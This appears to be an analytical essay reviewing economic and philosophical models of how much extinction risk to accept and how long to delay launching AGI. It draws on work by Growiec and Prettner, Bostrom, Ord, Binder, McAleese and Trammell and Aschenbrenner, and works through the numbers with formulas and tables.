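A chance of extinction changes the calculation because people who die can't benefit from growth. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) asked how large a chance of extinction a planner should accept in exchange for the growth that advanced AI might bring. The economist Charles Jones (2024) had treated developing such AI as a single gamble. Growiec and Prettner extended his work to cases in which the danger comes later or builds up gradually.

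In the simplest case, the world can do without the AI and keep growing at 1.75% a year. Or it can build the AI, which either kills everyone immediately or raises growth to, for example, 30%. If W₀ is the discounted wellbeing of the world without the AI and W₁ that of the world in which it works well, the planner should accept a chance of extinction up to

1 − W₀ ÷ W₁

To measure wellbeing, Growiec and Prettner use a standard formula in which consumption C gives

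(C^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

When θ is 1, this becomes the logarithm of C, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount however rich people already are. When θ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and wellbeing can never exceed 1 ÷ (θ − 1). If θ is 2, the ceiling is 1, and someone with ten times the minimum consumption has a wellbeing of 0.9. That person could gain at most another 0.1 from getting richer but would lose the whole 0.9 in an extinction. The curvature of the formula therefore matters a great deal when weighing growth against the risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner quote Jones as writing that the gains from consumption diminish sharply as it grows and "life becomes increasingly valuable".

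At a discount rate of 3%, the planner should accept a 45% chance of extinction if θ is 1, but only 0.28% if θ is 1.5 and about 0.001% if it is 2. (The 0.28% is from Growiec and Prettner's table; their text gives 0.0028%.) Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which they say most studies of individual behaviour support. They conclude that even a small chance of extinction justifies substantial spending on safety research, and that the world spends far too little on it.

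Their figures also depend heavily on how rich people are to begin with. Working backwards from their results gives a starting consumption about 47,000 times the level at which wellbeing is zero, which would fit consumption of $47,000 a year and zero wellbeing at $1 a year. Under that assumption, people today are so close to the ceiling on wellbeing that growth can add almost nothing. If wellbeing instead reached zero at one fiftieth of present consumption, or about $2.60 a day, the same formulas would justify much more risk.

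Growiec and Prettner compare building the AI with never building it, but deciding when to build it means comparing an earlier date with a later one. The table applies their formulas to both comparisons. The second assumes that launching a year later would be completely safe and that launching earlier brings the whole path of growth forward.

| Largest acceptable chance of extinction | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
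|---|---|---|---|
| AGI or never, today at 47,000 times the minimum | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| AGI or never, today at 50 times the minimum | 68% | 8.8% | 1.1% |
| One year earlier, today at 47,000 times the minimum | 1.3% | 0.01% | 0.00005% |
| One year earlier, today at 50 times the minimum | 2.0% | 0.33% | 0.05% |

The acceptable risks in the lower rows are much smaller because waiting a year gives up only a year's progress, not AGI itself. A planner with θ at 1.5 and the less extreme starting point should accept a risk of almost 9% if the alternative is no AGI at all, but should wait a year if that would remove a risk of just 0.33%. Every figure in the lower rows is also below the roughly three percentage points of added risk that each year saved could justify in the earlier example, which counted only money.

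If extinction would come later rather than at once, the planner's tolerance for it depends on how long people can enjoy the growth first. At the same discount rate and growth, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 42 years after AI took over with θ at 1, or at least 196 years after with θ at 1.5. A more patient planner accepts certain extinction only at a later date, but with θ at 1 accepts a larger chance of dying at once, because the rewards of survival lie mostly in the future.

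Growiec and Prettner warn that nobody knows whether θ can serve this purpose. Economists estimate it from choices such as how people spread their spending over time, and those choices may reveal little about how much extinction risk humanity should accept. The decision may also rest with a few company heads and political leaders who are unusually willing to take risks.

The paper's model also ties growth to danger by assuming that growth can reach 30% only if AI takes over the important decisions, because slow human decision-making would otherwise hold the economy back. If people could stay in charge and still have 10% growth, there would be much less reason to accept the risk of handing those decisions to AI, since at these values of θ most of the benefit comes from the rise to 10%. With θ at 1.5 and the paper's own starting point, raising growth to 10% justifies a risk of 0.18%, about two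 thirds of what 30% growth would justify.

The model also treats AGI only as a source of consumption. If AGI could cure diseases and lengthen lives, even rich people would have much to gain from it, so a planner who expected this would accept more risk to have it sooner.

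## What an earlier date is worth to people alive now

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AGI prevented nine in ten of those deaths, getting it a year sooner for an extra $44 billion, as the developer in the earlier example did, would cost about $800 per death prevented. At that price the money hardly matters, and the main argument against hurrying is that AGI might kill everyone.

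Bostrom weighs that danger against ordinary deaths, counting only people who are alive now. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation. The operation may kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease eventually will. The patient can wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom objects to the common comparison of AGI with Russian roulette because people can survive that game by refusing to play.

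### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching AGI today and never launching it. He assumes people have 40 years left on average without AGI, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (just over 30). If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

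With a catastrophe probability of x, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of life before and after AGI, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates, the general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Someone who also cares less about later years can add a discount rate to both death rates. The table gives Bostrom's thresholds without discounting and with a discount rate of 3% a year.

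| Largest acceptable catastrophe probability, now or never | Life after AGI no better | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, no discounting | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discounting | 44% | 72% | 94% |
| 60 years, no discounting | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 60 years, 3% discounting | 15% | 58% | 92% |

The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one today. At a 3% discount rate, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years are worth about 18. AGI would then less than double the value of a life unless it also made life better.

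One critic objected that the calculation treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom accepts in a footnote that the catastrophe probability can stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Read that way, the model would also justify killing 97% of humanity to give the other 3% very long lives, which almost everyone would find abhorrent. The critic added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse than the killing, since the surviving 3% could rebuild and have descendants.

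Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out how the gains are distributed. He also suggested that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. That distinction seems a stronger defence of not banning AGI than of launching it. A developer who launches a system that will probably kill everyone is doing more than allowing progress, and most of the people at risk have not agreed to it. The comparison with surgery also fails here, because a patient can refuse an operation.

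Other critics argued that some failures could be worse than death, for example if a few people used AGI to dominate everyone else forever. The model gives a failed launch a value of zero. If failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the threshold would fall from 97% to 49%. Bostrom points out that the model also errs in the other direction, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone.

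The choice between now and never also leaves out the option of launching later. If the probability of catastrophe is 95% today, launching now gives a life expectancy of 70 years, compared with 40 for never launching. But if safety research cut the risk by a tenth each year, launching after 15.5 years would give one of about 790 years, even after allowing for the people who die in the meantime.

### How long to wait

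Bostrom's basic timing model uses the same lifespans, but the catastrophe probability, P, falls as safety research advances. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%, before AGI and m₁ = 1 ÷ 1,400, or about 0.07%, after a successful launch.

Postponing the launch slightly affects a person's life expectancy in three ways. P falls, so the person is likelier to survive the launch. They may die while waiting, at a rate of m₀ a year, but this costs them the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which has a probability of 1 − P. They also live through the wait itself, and each year of it is worth 1/1,400 of the expected life after AGI, which is the same number as m₁. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

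yearly fall in P > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

The formulas in Bostrom's first appendix lead to the same rule. If P starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, life expectancy with a launch after t years is

(1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

The first term is the expected life before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch and then surviving it, multiplied by 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best wait of

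(1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

In the waiting rule, P falls by r × P a year, so the two sides are equal when P = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). The formula for the best wait gives the time P takes to fall to that level.

If the risk falls at a continuous 10% a year, waiting raises life expectancy only when the starting risk is above 19.4%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is about 0.3 years and adds seven weeks to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is about 9.5 years and raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 900.

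Bostrom's table uses yearly steps instead of a continuous rate, so its waits differ slightly.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
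| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(For a 95% risk that falls 1% a year, Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.)

The best launch date is latest when the risk starts high and safety research reduces it slowly. If the research achieves nothing, people die during the wait and the risk stays the same, and if it works very fast, only a short wait is needed. The risk at the best time to launch also depends on the pace of the research, and can be very high. It is 69% if the risk falls by 1% a year, and about 3% if the risk falls by half each year.

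The assumed lifespan of 1,400 years after AGI has very little effect on the best launch date. One critic complained that the figure was arbitrary and that a lifespan of a million years would have favoured an immediate launch in nearly every case. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily. But even if people lived forever after AGI, the best wait starting from a 50% risk would be 9.2 years instead of 9.5. A longer life after AGI raises the value of surviving the launch and the value of living long enough to see it by the same proportion.

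Another critic suspected that the launch would never come, because people repeating the calculation next year might still have 40 years left on average and decide to wait just as long again. That would happen only if the risk had not fallen. The rule depends on the current risk, so each year of safety progress shortens the remaining wait.

### How many people die while waiting

The death rate of 2.5% a year is a more serious problem. Bostrom chose it because, held constant, it gives an average of 40 more years of life. But most people die in old age, so a constant rate greatly overstates deaths over the next few years. With about 8.2 billion people alive, 2.5% would be 205 million deaths a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the population.

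The waiting rule depends on the chance of dying during the wait, so the lower death rate, 0.76% a year, is the right one for a short delay. If risk falls continuously at 10% a year, using this rate lowers the risk at which launching becomes best from 19% to about 6%. If the death rate stayed at 0.76%, the best wait would be about 11 years instead of four months from a starting risk of 20%, and about 21 years instead of nine and a half from 50%. The true waits would be somewhat shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

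This correction makes little difference at very low risks. At a 5% risk, launching immediately would still be about right if the risk fell 10% a year. But many people who expect AGI to be dangerous put the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 50%, and in that range the basic model greatly overstates the case for hurrying.

### Impatience, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then makes three changes to the basic model, one at a time. The table shows how they affect the best wait if the risk falls by 10% a year.

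| Assumptions | 20% risk today | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life after AGI twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And moderate risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the best wait because most of the benefit of a successful launch comes centuries later, while people who die in a failed launch lose years they value almost fully. The effect is much larger when safety research is slow. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years.

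Making life after AGI better instead shortens the best wait, because people spend each year of waiting in a worse world. A higher discount rate can then shorten the wait further. If life after AGI is twice as good and the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 7.7 years at a 1.5% discount rate and 5.7 years at 5%. But at a 3% rate, waiting is still best whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good life would be afterwards, because people must survive the launch to enjoy that life.

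Risk aversion enters through the formula

value of a life = (discounted, quality-adjusted years)^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

where a larger γ means that extra years add less to an already long life. With γ at zero, someone would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Bostrom thinks few people would accept such a bet. He sets γ at 0.26, based on estimates from health economics, so a life twice as long is worth about 1.7 times as much. This lengthens the waits, though by less than two years in the table.

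It is still mild caution. Growiec and Prettner's planner was far more cautious because, at the values of θ they preferred, wellbeing had a ceiling. Bostrom's formula has no such ceiling, so extra centuries of life keep adding value. Jones (2024) likewise found that people should accept much more risk from AI if it also reduces mortality. But nobody has had to choose between decades and centuries of life, so people's choices about ordinary lifespans may be a poor guide to γ at that scale.

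### Whether AGI would bring long lives, and whether anything else could

All these results assume that a successful AGI would extend lives immediately. Bostrom doubts that systems slightly short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. AGI might design better treatments and speed up the trials, but it would face the same obstacles.

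A fixed delay between AGI and the treatments has little effect on the best launch date. Suppose the treatments arrive 20 years after the launch. In the basic model, 39% of people die before then, and life expectancy after a successful launch falls from 1,400 years to about 865. But launching AGI a year later still delays the treatments by a year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls at a continuous 10% a year, the best wait increases only from about four months to six.

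However, an earlier AGI would save nobody if the treatments would be ready on the same date anyway, as the robots and power stations in the previous section would be. If that date depends on hospitals, drug factories or decades of observing patients, AGI could arrive several years later without any additional deaths.

Others doubted that everyone would get the treatments. If only one person in ten received them, or if they had a one in ten chance of working, life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. Starting from a 20% risk, with the same 10% rate of progress, the best wait would then be about two and a half years. If AGI raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the best wait would be 11 years. The argument for haste therefore holds even if it is quite doubtful that AGI would end ageing, but it is much weaker if AGI would only improve medicine in the ordinary way.

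Medicine might also overcome ageing without AGI. Bostrom agrees that this would be a reason to wait much longer. He imagines learning that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. People who waited 50 years for AGI would then face about as much danger as they now face in nine and a half years, because they would spend five years at today's rate and 45 at a tenth of it.

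His main tables assume that death rates stay the same until AGI arrives. His critics objected that he worked out detailed scenarios for safety research but never estimated how likely a life-extending breakthrough was without AGI. This matters because someone who would get a long life anyway has much more to lose. If a treatment as good as AGI's were certain to arrive in 30 years, life expectancy without AGI would be about 680 years instead of 40, and the now-or-never threshold would fall from 97% to 51%. With a 30% chance of such a treatment, the threshold would be 83%.

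Some critics also mentioned preserving people's brains after death so that future technology might revive them. Bostrom replied that progress on this or on longevity medicine would be a good way to make a later AGI preferable. But he noted that hardly anyone signs up for preservation, even though current methods may already work, and that longevity research has been slow so far.

### The old, the sick and the young

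The waiting rule also applies to individuals if m₀ is a person's own chance of dying in the coming year. If risk falls continuously at 10% a year, different people should want AGI to launch at very different levels of risk.

| Chance of dying this year | Risk at which launching becomes best |
|---|---|
| 0.07% (a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country) | Close to zero |
| 0.76% (the world average) | 6% |
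| 2.5% (the average in the basic model) | 19% |
| 10% (someone seriously ill) | 50% |
| 50% (someone terminally ill) | 83% |

A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that AGI is supposed to provide, so they lose almost nothing by waiting another year. For someone who will probably die next year, even a very dangerous launch may be the only chance of a long life. These figures include only each person's own lifespan and are based on the assumption that AGI would restore the sick to full health.

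People whose lives are going badly should also favour an earlier date, since they have less to lose and more to gain. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, someone whose life AGI would make twice as good should want it launched once the risk has fallen to 25%. If AGI would make their life ten times as good, they should accept a risk of 32%.

These differences put people's interests in conflict, and averaging those interests does not resolve the conflict. Bostrom considers giving extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off, a view that philosophers call prioritarianism. This would make the best date earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor tend to benefit from an earlier launch. People in poor countries can expect fewer remaining years than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average.

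On the view that a person who reaches about 70 has already had a full life, the launch should instead come much later, because older people would gain little from AGI while younger ones could lose decades of life. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which AGI might cure. He cites a study by Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that very old people still value their lives highly, though it doesn't show that they would want to live for centuries.

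Who makes the decision also matters. Bostrom warns that if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting, each generation of them may find its own reasons to postpone the launch, even if earlier leaders had planned for it. Competition between developers would probably prevent this, but a single dominant authority might delay forever.

Selfish leaders could also launch too soon. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) concludes that selfish actors who want to survive should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole, and that giving them better safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the danger. This could happen in Bostrom's basic model. Suppose a new technique immediately cuts the probability of catastrophe from 50% to 30%, and further research still reduces it by 10% a year. A decision-maker who follows the waiting rule will launch about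 five years earlier, at the same 19% risk. The launch will be safer only if the technique also speeds up later progress or the decision-maker uses some of the gain for extra safety.

### Children and the survival of humanity

Most people care about more than their own lifespan. A grandmother who would choose an early launch for herself may prefer a later one for her grandchildren, who can wait longer. Bostrom replies that younger people also care about their parents and grandparents, who can't wait as long, so the two concerns may roughly cancel out.

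This seems reasonable if people care only about how long their relatives live, but many also want their family, their country or humanity to continue after they die. Unlike an ordinary death at 80, extinction would defeat that wish. Critics of the paper argued that a calculation based on years of life leaves out this preference and so doesn't fully represent the interests of existing people. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk, which he had set aside.

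The critics also asked why Bostrom had counted only existing people. One compared this to advising someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't care whom they kill to do so. Others found that comparison unfair, because many people hold person-affecting views out of concern for others, believing it is more important to help existing people than to create new ones. Bostrom said he does not hold this view, all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more complete one. He was working out what each part implies before trying to combine them.

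He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving all possible future people equal weight. They spend much more on current services than on preventing climate change, for example, and leave large debts to later generations. His critics pointed out that governments plan to keep nuclear waste contained for hundreds of years, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

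Even a modest concern for the future could delay the best launch date by about a decade. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. In the basic model, with risk falling at a continuous 10% a year, they could wait about 10.6 years instead of four months if the risk started at 20%. If it started at 50%, they could wait about 20 years instead of nine and a half. In both cases, the probability of catastrophe at launch would be about 7% rather than 19%. People could choose this delay while agreeing with Bostrom about everything AGI would do for them and giving future generations much less than equal weight.

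## What an earlier date is worth to future generations

On the impersonal view, people who might live millions of years from now count as much as people alive today, and there could be far more of them. Delay is a loss because some of their lives would never happen, which is a reason for haste, but extinction would be much worse than any realistic delay because none of them would. Bostrom (2003) made both points in *Astronomical Waste*, more than twenty years before he calculated the best launch date for existing people.

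### Lives that never happen

Bostrom estimated how many people a civilisation spread across the nearby galaxies could support. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. Computers powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. If computers can run human minds, they could run this many at once:

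10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 3 × 10²⁸ for every second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer, he repeated the calculation assuming ten billion ordinary human beings around each star. Each second of delay then means over ten trillion fewer lives.

Bostrom rejected the apparent conclusion that a tiny speed-up does more good than almost anything else, because humanity might never reach the stars at all. He wrote that cutting the risk of extinction or permanent ruin by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

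He gave only an outline of this calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the future lasts L years, each year is worth v, and humanity has a chance p of reaching it. A delay of d years loses p × d × v, while one percentage point less risk gains 0.01 × L × v. The two are equal when

d = 0.01 × L ÷ p

If L is a billion years, d is at least 10 million. The enormous population doesn't affect this result, because v is on both sides and cancels out. The result depends on the future being very long, later years counting as much as earlier ones, and a delay shortening the future instead of shifting it.

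Bostrom's estimate that one percentage point less extinction risk is worth 10 million years of delay also requires humanity to stay safe after it survives the present dangers. The yearly risk would have to fall to about one in a billion. If it were still 0.1% after AGI, humanity's future would last 1,000 years on average, and one percentage point less risk would be worth only about ten years of delay. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anything people do today could keep the risk extremely low for long enough, according to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*.

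### When humanity's end moves too

Future people lose nothing from a delay if it also postpones the end of humanity. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord shows how much the timing of that end matters. He imagines a burst of progress that puts science, the economy and social norms a year ahead of where they would have been.

Suppose progress is brought forward by a year. If humanity ends on a fixed date, perhaps because the sun burns out, people lose a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final quality, which could be much higher. But progress may itself cause the end, for example through a weapon that destroys everyone soon after its invention. The end then also comes a year earlier, so people lose a year at today's quality of life without gaining one later.

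Two hypothetical histories show the difference. Humanity has ten decades left, the first worth 1, the second 2, and so on up to 10. A burst of progress then moves everything forward by a decade.

| Value of life | No burst | Burst, end at a fixed date | Burst, end at a fixed stage of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decade | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second decade | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Ninth decade | 9 | 10 | 10 |
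| Tenth decade | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Total for all ten | 55 | 65 | 54 |

The burst gains 10 if the date is fixed and loses 1 if the stage is fixed. Someone who doesn't know which is fixed should therefore favour the burst if the chance of a fixed date is above one in eleven. Ord considers this a promising defence of progress, but he doesn't estimate which kind of ending is more likely.

Discounting can make the burst look beneficial even though it lowers the total value of the fixed-stage history. At 3% a year, the burst adds about 2.9 to that history's present value, because nine decades improve before the loss comes at the end. Ord finds this troubling because the burst benefits people now at the expense of those who live at the end.

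Hurrying AGI differs from Ord's burst because it brings one technology forward and may leave others behind, including methods for keeping AGI safe. Ord calls such uneven changes differential progress. He warns that if advancing everything would be harmful but advancing some parts would help, advancing the other parts is probably even worse. So the value of an earlier AGI depends on which dangers it would bring forward and which it would remove.

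### Background risk and the risk of launching

Background risk, which philosophers call state risk, accumulates with time. Each year without AGI is another year in which a nuclear war or an engineered disease could destroy civilisation, and AGI might help to prevent that. The risk of the AGI transition, which they call step risk or transition risk, comes only once, at the launch, and waiting doesn't by itself increase it.

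Binder's 2021 model finds the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving both. If AGI works as intended, background risk ends. If it doesn't, everyone dies. Let b be the yearly background risk and S(T) the chance that a launch after T years is safe. The overall chance of survival is then

e^(−bT) × S(T)

The derivative of this is e^(−bT) × [S′(T) − b × S(T)], so waiting helps as long as

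S′(T) ÷ S(T) > b

The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional improvement in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the yearly background risk. If the launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, that happens when the risk is b ÷ (b + r), after a wait of

(1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (b + r) ÷ b]

In Binder's example, the background risk is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls by 10% a year. The best time to launch is when the launch risk reaches about 1%, which takes 39 years from a starting risk of 50%.

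| Launch after | Extinction before launch | Risk at launch | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 years | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 20 years | 2% | 7% | 91% |
| 39 years | 4% | 1% | 95% |
| 60 years | 6% | 0.1% | 94% |
| 100 years | 10% | Under 0.01% | 90% |

Most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first 20 years, and launching after 30 or 50 years instead of the optimal 39 lowers humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, Bostrom's basic model gave a best wait of about nine and a half years for existing people. That wait is shorter because a person is much more likely to die in any given year than humanity is to go extinct.

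The model leaves out the value of the years before launch and gives all good futures the same value. Leaving out those years matters little if the future is very long and undiscounted, because 39 years are a tiny part of a billion.

Waiting forever is never best in this model, because a constant background risk eventually kills everyone. If that risk is 0.1% a year, humanity would more likely than not have died out after about 690 years, so waiting longer than that can't be better than launching immediately at a 50% risk.

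### How dangerous it is to wait

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that launching artificial superintelligence immediately would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would remove about one percentage point. He took the risks of waiting from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which gives nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century, and natural dangers much less. Together these come to about 0.003% a year. On these estimates, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added, and even a delay of 1,000 years would add only about three percentage points.

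New technologies other than AI are more dangerous. *The Precipice* puts the risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 for other human-made ones, or about 8% in total. If AGI arrives before these technologies and works, it could help people handle them safely. McAleese concludes that developing AGI sooner might reduce total risk if these other dangers are larger than the danger from AI or are growing.

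But waiting is still better on his own numbers. If people wait 30 years, the AI risk drops to 20%. Even if the whole century's 8% background risk falls within that period, humanity's chance of survival is 0.92 × 0.8, or 74%, compared with 50% for an immediate launch. By Binder's rule, background risk would have to be above 2% a year to justify launching at once. The figures in *The Precipice* are far below that, though they are one philosopher's untestable judgements.

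While they delay AGI, people could also slow down other dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even several years of this could be quite valuable if powerful AI is near. McAleese points out that getting countries to cooperate on such a plan would be hard.

The best length of delay depends on the background risk and on how quickly safety research lowers the launch risk. The table shows the results of Binder's formula for a launch risk that starts at 50%.

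| Background risk per year | Launch risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 510 years | 74 years | 18 years |
| 0.1% | 170 years | 39 years | 11 years |
| 1% | Launch now | 17 years | 6 years |

In the middle column, the background risk varies more than 300-fold, but the best wait varies only about fourfold. So even a very rough estimate of background risk is useful if the estimate of how fast safety research works is reasonable.

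### Hurrying through a dangerous period

Binder and McAleese both assume that the launch risk falls with time, without modelling spending to reduce it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) examines how safety spending changes as a society gets richer, and concludes that faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk of catastrophe.

Their simplest model has no safety spending, and the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity passes through three stages of 50 years each, with yearly risks of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.05%, and is safe afterwards. Over the 150 years, the yearly risks add up to 0.175, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.175), or 84%. If progress is twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 92%, because people spend less time in each stage, even though they reach the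 most dangerous one sooner. A society that stops in the first stage keeps its 0.1% yearly risk and eventually dies out.

This argument only works if a safe stage lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner see safety spending as a reason to expect one. In their second model, better technology is more dangerous, but a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more, so the planner spends a larger share on safety. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough (θ above 1), the yearly risk rises and then falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely.

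In their example, the yearly risk to humanity's survival is now 0.1% and technology grows 2% a year. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is then about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the leap also meant launching AGI with less preparation, the gain would be canceled if the chance of a safe launch fell by about 1%. McAleese guesses that losing ten years of safety research would raise the launch risk by ten percentage points.

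Progress may also be dangerous because of its speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that yearly risk is proportional to the speed of technological advance raised to a power ζ. Without safety spending, the total risk of a given advance is then proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). If each new technology carries the same risk however many arrive at once, ζ is 1 and speed doesn't affect the total risk. Doubling the speed increases the total risk by 41% if ζ is 1.5 and reduces it by 29% if ζ is 0.5.

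Good policy makes speed safer in more of these cases, partly because one precaution can cover several dangers. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, protects against accidents at every laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates this effect, because each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

AGI seems to fit another of their examples better. In that example, safety improves with time, however fast technology advances. The yearly risk at time t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, catastrophe is certain. AGI would resemble this case if safety researchers need years to learn from experiments and extra money can't replace those years. Much of the wealth that could pay for safety would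 also come only after the launch, too late to make it safer.

An earlier version of the theory was less optimistic. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) models an economy in which inventors can work on either ordinary or safety technology. Aschenbrenner found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy is much more dangerous and research has rapidly diminishing returns. In the latest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a reason not to halt all technological progress, but it leaves open whether AGI should come sooner than other technologies.

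The optimistic results also depend on governments spending sensible amounts on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly one dollar per million dollars of output. They think this greatly understates the effort because it leaves out regulation and work on smaller disasters. But they accept that slowing technology could reduce total risk if policy failed badly enough for long enough.

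Such a failure is plausible. Growiec and Prettner warn that people may fail to coordinate on increasing safety spending, or may recognise the danger only after AI systems with fixed goals have gained control. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's argument, objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology no matter how rich they are.

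### Whether a delay would make AGI safer

The case for waiting depends on people using the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A developer that used all its computing power for safety research could halve the danger from a given system every 2.9 months. Reducing the final system's danger to roughly 1% a month would take almost six halvings, or about 17 months. If the research were half as productive, it would take nearly three years.

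These numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan emphasises that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

A delay without useful safety research can increase the risk, because AI systems already in use may be dangerous too. If they carried a 1% chance of catastrophe each month, a year's pause that didn't make them safer would add a risk of about 11%.

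If background risk is low, a delay that achieves nothing lowers the chance of survival by much less than a successful one raises it. In Binder's example, waiting 39 years raises the chance of survival from 50% to 95% if safety research works, and lowers it to 48% if the research fails. Waiting is better if the research has more than about a 4% chance of working. With a background risk of 1% a year and a wait of 17 years, that threshold rises to about 23%. People could also stop waiting once it was clear that the research was failing, which would reduce the loss.

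### People who may never exist

Discounting the value of future people's lives greatly weakens the case for delay. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a billion-year future of constant yearly value is worth about as much as 100 years without discounting. Reducing the risk by one percentage point then justifies about a year of delay instead of 10 million years. At 3%, it justifies four months, as in the example that counted only money.

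If life after AGI is so much better that the years before it hardly matter, discounting has the same effect as adding the discount rate to the background risk in Binder's formula. A 1% discount rate would shorten the 39-year wait to about 16 years. If life after AGI is no better than life before it, discounting lengthens the wait, as it did in the basic model for existing people.

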